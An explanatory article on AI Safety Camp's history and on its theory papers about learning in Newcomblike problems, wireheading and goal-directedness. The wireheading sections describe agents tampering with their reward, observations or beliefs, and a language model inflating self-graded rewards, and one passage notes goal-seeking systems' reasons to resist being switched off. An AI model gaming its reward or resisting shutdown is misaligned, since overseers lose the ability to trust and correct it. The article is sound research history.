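# AI Safety Camp theory projects and online alignment reading groups

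## How the camp and the reading groups work

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time research programme for people who want to help make advanced AI safe. Someone proposes a project and recruits a small team, which works on it for about three months, now entirely online. Volunteers started the camp in 2018, and it has run eleven editions so far. Online reading groups are less structured. A few people in different countries meet by video or chat to work through a difficult text on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. People can take part in either format without moving house or quitting a job.

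A minority of AISC projects involve mathematical theory. Those projects, and many of the reading groups, draw on a small field called agent foundations.

### Agent foundations and embedded agency

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person or a chess program. Researchers ask what it means for an agent to have a goal, what it should believe about its own future choices, and whether it would keep its goals if it could rewrite itself. They hope the answers will hold for AI systems far more capable than any that exist. Many AI safety researchers don't share that hope and would rather run experiments on current models.

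The central difficulty is easiest to see by starting from the textbook agent, who resembles a person playing a video game. The player sits outside the game. At each step the player presses a button, the screen shows something, and the game is just a rule that turns the buttons pressed so far into the next picture. The player can consider every possible game μ, give each one a weight w(μ) for how likely it seems, and work out the expected score V(π, μ) of each strategy π in each game. The best strategy is then the one that maximises

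Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all the games μ.

Nothing that happens on the screen can reach out and alter the player's brain.

A robot cleaning a room, by contrast, is made of the same kind of matter as the room, and the formula starts to fail. The robot's memory is a small piece of the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world, which would have to include the robot itself. Its actions are physical events that a good enough model would already predict. If its program will in fact make it turn right, it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it turned left. The robot can also break, copy itself, or change its own code, and then it has to decide how far to trust the result. Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out the contrast in a series of illustrated essays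 in 2018.

Very few people are paid to work on agent foundations. The work yields no product, so companies have little reason to fund it, and it doesn't fit neatly into a university department of mathematics, philosophy or computer science. For years the main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, but it parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. The field's essays were on public forums where anyone could read them, so people in many places followed it, usually while working another job.

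The people who started AISC are fairly typical of that wider readership. *Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp* (Remmelt, 2018) introduced them. Linda Linsefors had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Grenoble, worked at a lab in Umeå, and had studied AI and AI safety online for about a year. Nandi Schoots, a pure mathematician, was a data scientist in the Netherlands and also belonged to an AI safety study group. Tom McGrath was writing a thesis in London that included statistical models of animal behaviour. Remmelt Ellen, who posted the proposal under a first name only, ran operations for a Dutch charity network. According to AISC, the camp began when Linsefors went looking for people to work with and raised the problem at a London conference in November 2017.

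### From proposal to presentation

The founders thought people could explore a question remotely but needed intensive contact to finish it, so the plan Remmelt described had several months of online preparation, at five to ten hours a week, followed by two weeks together in one place. The organisers also wanted questions that were close to existing papers and that a team could divide among its members, and they avoided anything "conceptually complex or open-ended". They conceded that this favoured incremental research. These criteria were an odd fit for agent foundations, which was still first on their list of four topics.

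The first camp followed a shortened version of the plan, with about six weeks of online preparation and then ten days in a hostel on Gran Canaria. Two more in-person camps followed. In 2020 the pandemic forced the organisers to move a camp planned for Toronto onto video calls at short notice. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen later named that camp and the Madrid one before it as the two weakest. From 2021 the organisers spread the online camp over months instead of ten days.

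In the current process, a research lead (project lead in the newer wording) proposes a project, picks the team and directs the work. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp took proposals until 28 September 2025. Research leads needed some experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier camp, but the idea did not have to be their own. Everyone who applied on time was guaranteed at least one call with an organiser. Organisers then commented on the written plan, with help from former leads, and applicants had until 19 October to improve it.

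The organisers judged only the improved version. They asked how success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do the work in three months, and whether the lead had the skill and time to finish it. They also looked for possible harm, above all the risk of speeding up AI capabilities.

AI Safety Camp posted the accepted proposals on its website on 1 November and took applications from prospective team members until the 23rd. Project leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. After an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, the teams worked for fourteen weeks, meeting once a week and otherwise choosing their own hours. The organisers expected each person to work ten hours a week, for a total of 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. Earlier editions required less; the 2024 minimum was five hours a week. An outside assessment, *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*,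 put a team's work at about a hundred hours, which, like the other figures, is little time for a hard theoretical problem.

The edition was to end with final presentations at an online conference in late April. Organisers advise people not to commit at the start to anything beyond that date, but they encourage teams that get on well to continue for as long as they like.

Team selection is the step that has changed most. At Gran Canaria the organisers accepted people first and let teams form around the most popular topics. In 2022 established mentors picked the topics. Since 2023 leads have chosen their own team members. AI Safety Camp explained in a funding appeal that central reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a specialised project, whereas a lead usually knows who would be good to work with for three months. Relying on leads also means the camp doesn't have to compete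 for the time of a few well-known researchers. In a reply to critics under AI Safety Camp's appeal of early 2024, Linsefors stressed that a lead is not a mentor. Leading one project from a written plan is much easier than giving a beginner general guidance, and leads make up for their inexperience by doing some of the work themselves.

This allows unfashionable theory projects. Linsefors thought there was a good chance that nobody had yet come up with the idea that solves alignment, and so accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent story of how it would help and no large downside. Chris Leong, a 2020 participant who later returned as a lead, was grateful to the camp but wanted it to filter projects more. In a comment on Ellen's fundraiser, Leong argued that newcomers are badly placed to judge which directions are worth their time. Linsefors replied that every project already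 needs a theory of impact that makes sense.

For the 2024 edition, the organisers rejected a third of the proposals on restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. Still, requiring a plan to make sense under some set of reasonable assumptions sets a low bar, and Leong seems to have a point. AI Safety Camp itself now intends to examine research assumptions more rigorously when people apply.

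### The editions so far

The table uses AI Safety Camp's own statistics for the first ten editions and its published plans for the eleventh. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists team applications for the next edition as open from 13 to 29 November 2026. Work will start in January 2027 if the organisers keep to their usual calendar.

| Edition | Dates | Format | Participants | Projects |
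|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 12–22 April 2018 | In person, Gran Canaria | 20 | 5 |
| AISC2 | 4–14 October 2018 | In person, near Prague | 27 | 10 |
| AISC3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | In person, Madrid | 28 | 9 |
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online | 24 | 6 |
| AISC5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | 22 | 12 |
| AISC6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | Online | 45 | 13 |
| AISC7 | 9–18 October 2022 | In person, near Prague, by invitation | 11 | 3 |
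| AISC8 | 4 January–18 June 2023 | Online | 65 team members and 14 leads | 16 |
| AISC9 | 13 January–25 April 2024 | Online | 159, leads included | 29 at the outset |
| AISC10 | 11 January–20 April 2025 | Online | 156 team members | 31 |
| AISC11 | 10 January–27 April 2026 (planned) | Online | – | 27 |
| AISC12 | 2027 | Online (planned) | – | – |

The counts differ slightly between pages. AI Safety Camp elsewhere counted 14 teams in the eighth edition, and Ellen gave a count of 32 projects for the tenth.

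AI Safety Camp has given different participant counts for its ninth edition. In January 2024 it reported 130 participants in 26 projects, but it later gave the total as 159. The difference of 29 matches the number of projects at the outset, each of which had a lead, so the smaller figure almost certainly covers only team members and the larger one adds the leads. The organisers or leads cancelled five of the 29 projects and two split in half, which left 26. The statistics also include a count of 122 team members, with no explanation for why it is eight lower than the January figure.

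As the camp grew, participants reported being less likely to ask people outside their own team for help. Since 2020 the organisers have asked participants how likely they would be to contact someone for help, on a scale where 5 is best. The average for teammates has stayed between 4.0 and 4.3, but the average for people on other teams fell from 3.28 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. Between 19 and 44 people answered each time, and the organisers didn't ask the question at the in-person camps, so the results can't show that meeting in person would have done better. They do suggest that an online participant mostly gets to know a handful of people, which for a theorist on a team of four probably means the three teammates.

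There may have been few other theorists to meet. Only a few of the projects AI Safety Camp announced for 2026 are theory of the kind described above. Others design permits for large training runs, make short videos about the risk of losing control of AI, or study how language models collude in market games.

### Two kinds of reading group

The camp and the reading group have a common origin. In 2018 AI Safety Camp described its method as an "online study group culminating in an intensive in-person research camp". A reading group is roughly the online study group without the research project.

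In the simpler kind of group, people discuss an essay or chapter picked by the host. Everybody reads it beforehand or in silence at the start of the call, and then they talk about what they didn't understand and what they don't believe. Newcomers can drop in for a single week, and missing a week does little harm. But a person can spend an hour agreeing with an argument and be unable to use it the next day.

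The other kind of group works through exercises. Participants try problems on their own, then compare solutions and look for gaps. In a typical warm-up, they take a row of blue and green dots, with a blue dot at the left end and a green one at the right, and prove that the number of neighbouring pairs with different colours is odd. (The colour switches at each such pair, and only an odd number of switches gets from blue to green.) The two-dimensional version of this result leads to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and fixed points often come up when an agent has to reason about its own reasoning. Exercises expose confusion quickly, but they also build on one another, so anyone who misses two sessions may not come back. Subjects like infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which beliefs are sets of probability distributions, need this kind of practice.

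Reading groups usually have no selection process, deadline or final presentation. This makes them nearly free to run but very hard to assess, since a group that met every week for a year may leave little record beyond a chat channel.

### Engagement and output

A remote format can keep people involved and help them produce something, but either can happen without the other. A reading group may keep its members for years without publishing anything, while a team may have no further contact after finishing a paper.

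Attendance is the first sign of engagement. In the ninth edition, 108 of the 122 team members in AI Safety Camp's statistics stayed to the end, a good result for unpaid or barely paid evening work. It is better evidence when a team carries on after the programme has stopped organising it, and better still when someone returns for another edition knowing how much time it takes. The statistics list about 39 repeat attendants over ten editions. Four former participants returned as leads in 2023, about five in 2024 and at least nine in 2025.

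Output means papers, forum posts, teaching material, funding for further work, and people who stay in the field. AI Safety Camp used similar categories in its report on its tenth edition. The founders had set themselves stricter targets. Remmelt wanted first drafts from three of five teams by the end of the camp, at least three promising draft papers within six months, and at least three participants with funding or a research post within a year.

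By AI Safety Camp's account, the first camp met the last of these in under a month. But many of the participants were already junior researchers, and some would surely have found funding or a post anyway. The camp can take credit only for its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe how 2018 would have gone without the camp, so the evidence for this effect consists largely of participants' own guesses.

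## Reinforcement learning in Newcomb's problem: a paper begun at the first, in-person camp

Probably the strongest theory paper to come out of AISC began at the first camp, on Gran Canaria in April 2018. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse formed a team there called Safe AF. Unlike the later online teams, they spent ten days in the same building. A month later, Linsefors and a fellow organiser reported that the team was writing a paper. It appeared in December 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which selected it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers.

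Most of the work after the camp was probably remote. Like the other teams, the four had prepared online before they met, and there seems to be no public account of how they worked after they went home. When the paper came out, Bell was at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Skalse at Oxford and Oesterheld at Duke University in North Carolina, while Linsefors was independent. Bell and Skalse could easily have met in England, but the whole team is unlikely to have met often. The ten days in the hostel were less than one per cent as long as the time between the camp and the conference. The paper looks like a long remote collaboration with an in-person start, so it is an imperfect comparison for the online editions.

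### An environment that responds to the policy

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one holding $1,000. Beforehand, a very good predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. One argument favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The opposing argument is that people who take only the opaque box tend to leave with a million dollars.

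Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked which choice a standard learning program would end up making.

They studied value-based reinforcement learning. A program of this kind tries actions, receives rewards, and keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate a little towards r:

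new Q(a) = (1 − α) · old Q(a) + α · r,

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. (If the action also leads to a new situation, the program adds the discounted value of that situation to r.) A second rule turns the estimates into behaviour. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries something else. A softmax learner takes every action with some probability and favours those with higher estimates, more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls. The resulting list of probabilities is the learner's policy.

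In textbook theory, rewards depend on the situation and the action. Bell and colleagues let them depend on the policy too, and called the result a Newcomblike decision process. In their version of the puzzle, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with the same probability. In most other versions, the predictor guesses the actual choice with some fixed accuracy, so each choice has a fixed average payoff and ordinary learning methods can handle the problem. Bell and colleagues thought their version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its choices while anyone with its source code can work out the odds.

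The paper's everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose a test car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which to expect. Careful driving will probably look worth the extra minutes. But once a whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of its cars, and careful driving works less well than it did in the test. This is a mild case of embedded agency, since the world contains people who expect the agent to behave in a certain way.

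### Why the learner takes both boxes

If the learner takes one box with probability p, the average payoffs are

one box: 1,000,000p
both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000.

At p = 0.9, taking one box pays $900,000 on average and taking both pays $901,000. The learner finds that taking both pays more and does it more often, so p falls. At p = 0.5 the payoffs are $500,000 and $501,000, so taking both still looks better. As long as the estimates keep up with the current policy, this continues until p reaches 0, where the learner takes both boxes every time and gets $1,000. Its average payoff over the two choices is 1,000 + 999,000p, which is highest at p = 1. The learner misses this because it compares the two actions, correctly, at the current p but never compares policies with different values of p.

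Bell and colleagues described the end point with a term from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is a best action, given that the environment is responding to that policy. Write q<sub>π</sub>(a) for the expected reward of action a when the environment responds to policy π. Then π is ratifiable if

π(a) > 0 only for actions a that maximise q<sub>π</sub>(a).

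Always taking one box fails this test, because the opaque box is then full and taking both would pay $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Always taking both boxes passes, because the opaque box is then empty and taking it alone would pay nothing instead of $1,000.

The main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. This requires that the learner, in the long run, take only the actions with the highest estimated values, and that those estimates become accurate if the policy converges. To prove it, suppose the policy converges to π. The estimates then approach the true values q<sub>π</sub>, so in the long run the learner takes only actions that maximise q<sub>π</sub>, which is what ratifiable means. Bell and colleagues showed that Q-learning and two other standard algorithms meet the accuracy condition if rewards change continuously with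 the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

A learner that stops exploring has to satisfy only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes pay equally well. A policy that always takes the same action meets this condition trivially, so a learner that settled on one-boxing early and never tried two-boxing again could keep getting the million.

A ratifiable policy can also be mediocre in a simple coordination game. Suppose a learner plays against a copy of itself, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because a player who alone switched to a would get nothing. The learner can therefore settle on b and earn half of what it would get by always choosing a.

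Someone who thinks a rational player takes both boxes may not see the Newcomb result as a failure. That disagreement matters less to a designer, who chooses the program before the predictor examines it and would rather have the million. Bell and colleagues suggested one possible solution, estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions, but left open whether it would be practical.

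### Problems in which learning never settles

If rewards vary continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues proved existence using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's.

In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects to find the traveller. Escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to pick each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city, so it can never settle on a policy.

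A softmax learner can mix its choices. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, so the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably reached that policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also built a three-action example, the Repellor Problem, and proved that a softmax learner almost surely never converges on it. The problem's only ratifiable policy takes the three actions equally often, and near that policy the rewards push the learner away.

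In Bell and colleagues' last example, which is closer to an ordinary game, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the learner. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −10. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between favourite moves, and the cycles got longer. That fits its learning method, which averaged over the whole past, so each reversal needed more new evidence than the one before. They conjectured that neither kind of learner settles in this game, but couldn't prove it.

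Even if a policy keeps changing, the long-run share of each action might settle. For problems with a single situation, Bell and colleagues proved that all actions with a lasting share must be equally good when the learner plays each one all the time. If there are several such actions, then while the learner mostly plays one of them, some other action must look at least as good.

These conditions still allow a learner to take one box in almost every round of Newcomb's problem, provided that its policy never settles. Occasionally its experiments would make taking both boxes look better, and it would switch. The predictor would then leave the opaque box empty, and after a few payoffs of $1,000 the learner would go back to taking one box. The main theorem rules out settling on one box, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learners take both boxes.

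### The wireheading paper from the third edition

The third camp led to a smaller paper that took much less time, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019). Majha, Sarkar and Zagami finished it within seven weeks of the camp's end and presented a poster that summer at an AI safety workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Sarkar had also been on a team at the second camp.

In AI, wireheading means that an agent gets reward by corrupting its own workings instead of doing its task. The name comes from experiments in which rodents stimulated their own brains through an electrode. Majha and colleagues started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that has unlimited computing power and is entirely outside its environment. They then moved its parts into the environment one at a time and asked which parts the agent would benefit from tampering with. The table applies their six categories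 to a cleaning robot.

| What the agent changes | What a cleaning robot might do | When it has a reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored reward with the highest number | Whenever it can |
| Reward function | Rewrite the scoring rule so that every room gets full marks | Whenever it can |
| Observation | Feed itself a fixed picture of a clean room | If rewards depend on observations |
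| Observation function | Alter its vision software so that every room looks clean | If rewards depend on observations |
| Belief | Edit its memory to say that the room is clean | If rewards depend on beliefs |
| Belief update | Replace its reasoning with a routine that always concludes the room is clean | If rewards depend on beliefs |

The last two rows concern a proposal to reward agents for what they believe about the world. An earlier researcher suggested this because a robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Majha and colleagues pointed out that rewarding beliefs gives the agent a reason to tamper with them.

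Majha and colleagues simulated the first four categories in small grid worlds where a special blue tile did the tampering. One of the simulations was an existing demonstration. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile. This is weak evidence, because the programmers had supplied a tile that gives maximal reward, and a reward-maximising agent could hardly do anything else. The classification is more useful than the simulations. The paper also formally defines agents that are vulnerable to wireheading, but Majha and colleagues conceded that the definition may include an agent that usefully repairs its designer's mistakes.

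Most of the other theory work from the in-person camps was less substantial. A team from the second camp presented a paper on detecting corrupted rewards at the same IJCAI workshop, and others wrote forum posts on human preferences and on keeping agents correctable. Linsefors reported that a team from the first camp, which worked on bounded rationality, won funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to continue.

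### Later use of the two papers

Some mainstream machine learning researchers have read the Newcomb paper. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) studied systems whose deployment changes their environment, such as recommenders that alter their users' habits. They called the subject mostly unexplored and named the Newcomb paper as a "possible exception".

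Mandal and colleagues' central idea is a performatively stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment it brings about. This is nearly the definition of ratifiability, although they thought the earlier set-up had no notion of equilibrium. They came to the idea through work on prediction, so the camp paper seems to have come first without influencing theirs much. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the earlier work in this line had aimed for the stable policy, even though it may be suboptimal.

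A more direct successor came from SPAR, another AI safety research programme. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) cited the Newcomb result as part of their motivation and took test problems, including Death in Damascus, from Bell and colleagues' paper. Their agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed value. In a Newcomb problem with payoffs of 10 and 1, it takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy α exceeds 0.55, which is where 10α overtakes 10(1 − α) + 1. The agent avoids the failure Bell and colleagues described because it compares policies, but it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. How an agent could learn such a problem from experience remains open.

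The wireheading paper has had less influence. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) cites it in a list of theoretical discussions but doesn't use its six categories. In their experiment, Africa and Ting rewarded a language model according to the grades it gave its own summaries. The model's rewards rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. The field also didn't settle on the broad sense of "wireheading". The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the word only for direct tampering with the reward signal and has other names for the rest.

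### How much credit the camp deserves

The Newcomb team were not beginners. Oesterheld was already an expert on almost exactly this subject. Oesterheld (2019) examined which decision theory an agent follows when an overseer scores its actions, and he had written separately on learning in Newcomb-like problems the year before. He did part of that work at the Foundational Research Institute, which also supported the camp paper. Linsefors was already a trained physicist. Four months after the camp, CHAI (2018), a research centre at Berkeley, listed her among MIRI's participants in a workshop for research interns.

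The camp therefore probably helped more by bringing these four people together and giving them ten uninterrupted days than by teaching them to do research. Bell and colleagues thanked its organisers and funders for supporting the project. Without the camp, this paper probably wouldn't exist, though Oesterheld would probably have written something about learning and Newcomb's problem anyway.

The camp seems to have contributed more to the wireheading paper than to the Newcomb paper, since Majha and colleagues wrote that they did major work on it there. They also got feedback on the topic from Tom Everitt and Vanessa Kosoy, two established researchers. But the Newcomb team is better evidence of lasting engagement, because its members were still working together years after the organisers stopped arranging anything for them.

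## Goal-directedness and modularity: two teams from the early online editions

The Newcomb and wireheading papers assumed that their agents had a goal, because a programmer had written one down as a reward. At the 2020 camp (AISC4), the first to run online, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang asked how to tell whether a system has a goal. Two years later, at AISC6, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall asked why some systems divide into separate parts, as a body divides into organs, while others do not. Both teams published on public forums, and some members of each kept working together after the camp.

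### Trying without succeeding

Many arguments about dangerous AI start from a system that pursues a goal. Such a system has a reason to acquire money or computers, or to stop people from switching it off, because these help with almost any goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had questioned whether capable AI has to be goal-directed, but he relied on intuition to say which systems are.

Defining a goal-directed system as one that maximises a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, would include every system, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a person's involuntary twitch is optimal under the function that gives 1 to exactly the movements the person makes and 0 to all others.

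The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a more useful test, which was to treat a system as having a goal if that helps to predict its behaviour. Hardly anyone can guess the next move of AlphaGo, a Go program, but anyone who knows that it is trying to win can predict that it probably will. In *Focus*, a forum post from about a month after the camp, Shimi accepted the test but objected to how some people applied it. AlphaGo consistently loses to AlphaZero, a later program that is strictly better at Go, so the prediction that AlphaGo will reach its goal fails, even though it is trying to win just as much as before. A human beginner can also be trying to win and still lose.

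Shimi used "focus" for how much a system is trying to reach a goal, whether or not it succeeds. To measure it, start with a goal G, which is a set of states such as all the winning positions. Give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else. Then collect every policy that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including clumsy ones from the middle of training, and call the collection Pol(G). The focus of a policy π is

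focus(π, G) ∝ 1 / d(π, Pol(G)),

where d is the distance from π to the collection, for instance the share of situations in which π acts differently from the nearest policy in it. A weak player can have as much focus as a champion if some half-trained program would play the same way.

Shimi acknowledged that training can start from any policy, so if no training at all is enough, every policy belongs to the collection. He suggested admitting a policy only after training had updated its estimate for every state. Readers pointed out that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable, so the condition would make competence a requirement again. The program would also never face an unfamiliar situation, where having a goal should matter most. Shimi dropped the condition without a replacement.

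Very broad goals are another difficulty. A robot built only to fetch bananas also seems fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". One reader suggested comparing behaviour across many environments, including a room that has no bananas but does have a chessboard one move from checkmate. Shimi liked the idea but thought the broader goal would always score at least as high. That seems wrong here, because a program trained on the broader goal would play the winning move, while the banana robot would ignore the board.

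The choice of distance matters too. For example, two agents could be in a long corridor of rooms where they can always either go on to the next room or return to the first. One gets its reward in room 10 and the other in room 11. They choose differently only in room 10, so in a long enough corridor each counts as almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. Shimi replied that perhaps behaviour couldn't separate the two goals, but anyone watching would see one agent turn back at room 10 and the other at room 11. This difference barely affects the measure because it gives equal weight to thousands of rooms that neither agent enters.

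Another reader had been working on a similar model, in which an agent searches for a plan with limited computation. The agent can plan badly because its search method is poor, which is a lack of competence, or because its search budget is small, which is a lack of effort. This is probably a better way to make Shimi's distinction, since it doesn't require listing everything that reinforcement learning could produce.

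### Five tests for a definition

Shimi, Campolo and Collman kept working together after the camp and published a long literature review in January 2021. They looked for intuitions about goal-directedness that recurred inside and outside AI safety, and turned them into tests that a definition should pass.

| Topic | What a good definition should do |
|---|---|
| Goals | Exclude at least some utility functions, since otherwise all behaviour has a goal |
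| Explanation | Make goals more useful for prediction, compared with a mechanical account, the more goal-directed a system is |
| Generalisation | Imply that more goal-directed systems adapt better when their environment changes |
| Far-sightedness | Imply that more goal-directed systems take account of more distant consequences |
| Competence | Require only a minimal ability to reach the goal, but have efficiency increase with goal-directedness |

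The explanation test has some experimental support. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had compared two kinds of explanation for paths through a small simulated world. Their method classed running in circles as the behaviour of a device, because a simple mechanical rule explains it, and heading straight for one area as the behaviour of an agent. Far-sightedness has less general support. It came up almost only in writing on AI safety, where the concern is long-term plans.

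The competence test refined what Shimi had written about focus. It depends on how directly a system moves towards its goal, and mostly not on how far it can get. A beginner at chess makes roundabout moves but still passes, because on Dennett's view the beginner is acting sensibly on poor beliefs about the game. The three reviewers weren't sure that efficiency was essential. They discussed a proposal for AI that picks at random among its better options instead of the very best, which would make it less efficient but still usually let it reach the goal.

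Shah said in a comment on a draft that the section on explanation was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals but couldn't reveal much about the risks from AI. Shimi and his colleagues had only a partial answer, which was that human intuitions should be more reliable for systems that people can explain in terms of goals.

The camp deserves limited credit for all this. In *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, Adam Shimi (2020) introduced the team's informal posts as the ideas of their individual authors more than a group consensus, and he wrote five of the first six. He was already working on goal-directedness before he applied to the camp. Remmelt Ellen judged, in the camp's own list of outputs, that Shimi would probably have written about as much without it. This is fairly convincing because Ellen, as an organiser, has little reason to understate the camp's effect. The camp more plausibly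 gave Shimi collaborators. The other three members all gave feedback on *Focus*, and two of them worked on the review with him.

### How researchers measure goal-directedness now

Researchers have since produced measures that work on actual systems. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's test into a formula. They ask how much better someone can predict a system's actions by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice:

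score = (average log-probability of the actions, given the goal) − log(1/n),

where n is the number of available actions. To avoid assuming that the system is any good at reaching the goal, they consider one model of its behaviour for every possible level of success and use the model that predicts best.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based model predicts this with probability 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 and a random one scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the cheese is just as useful for predicting its behaviour.

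This resembles focus, but uses a precise family of policies instead of everything that reinforcement learning could produce. The resemblance doesn't show influence. In their discussion of related work, MacDermott and colleagues mention Oesterheld, from the Newcomb team, but not Shimi. Their measure doesn't separate trying from succeeding as sharply as Shimi wanted, because the mouse that makes mistakes scores lower than the perfect one.

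Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, came closer to separating the two. (Tom Everitt, a co-author of both papers, had also given feedback to the wireheading team.) They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was slightly off. The experimenters first tested how well the model estimated the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower someone with that skill would build. If random choice gives 15 centimetres, the model's skill would allow 17, and its tower is 16, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score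 1 if its tower is as tall as its skill allows.

Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because the models stopped measuring too soon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. All these models are now old, so the method will stay relevant longer than the scores.

Everitt and his co-authors cite Shimi as one of several researchers who, they say, failed to separate goal-directedness from capability. The cited work, from 2021, is presumably the literature review. The criticism is rather unfair, because Shimi's team spent much of its time trying to separate the two. The citation is still the clearest evidence that the camp's work reached later researchers, though nothing suggests that they took their formula from the camp's work.

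Another of Shimi's camp posts argued that goal-directedness is a matter of behaviour, not internal structure. Newer work often looks at both, and the question that Shimi's team started with is still open. An agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, not the goal, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) checks the agent's capabilities, varies the environment, and then tests whether goal-relevant information can be read from the model's internal activity before and after it reasons. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to find out whether it stores a goal or only appears to have one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) returns to the mouse and cheese example to argue that goal-directedness isn't an objective property.

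### Selection theorems and modules

The 2022 team started by asking why evolution gave animals distinct organs, when the small neural networks that programmers evolve on a computer usually end up with everything connected to everything else.

John Wentworth, the independent researcher who mentored the team, had proposed looking for selection theorems. A selection theorem says what internal structure a selection process, such as training or evolution, will favour. Traders are a simple illustration. One who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and go round in circles until the money runs out. A market that removes bankrupt traders therefore favours those with consistent preferences. Bushnaq, Griffin and McDougall wanted a similar result that would say when selection favours modules. (A team in 2024 worked on a related question, whether strong optimisation implies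 an agent.)

The team hoped this would eventually help people find goals inside AI systems. If a network kept its goal in a separate module, researchers could look for it there. They imagined training a weak AI until its goal was right, freezing the module that held the goal, and then making the rest of the system more capable. They highly doubted this would work and offered it only as an illustration.

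First they needed a way to measure modularity. The standard one comes from the mathematics of networks. As LessWrong's *Modularity*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum, explains, a module is a group of nodes with more connections among themselves than chance would produce. For a simple network with m connections, divide the nodes into groups and compute

Q = Σ [e/m − (d/2m)²], summed over the groups,

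where e is the number of connections inside a group and d is the number of connection ends attached to its nodes. The first term is the share of connections that stay inside the group, and the second is the share expected by chance. Take two triangles joined by a single line. There are seven connections, and each triangle has e = 3 and d = 7, so Q = 2 · (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives 0. Researchers look for the division with the highest Q and compare the result with randomly connected networks.

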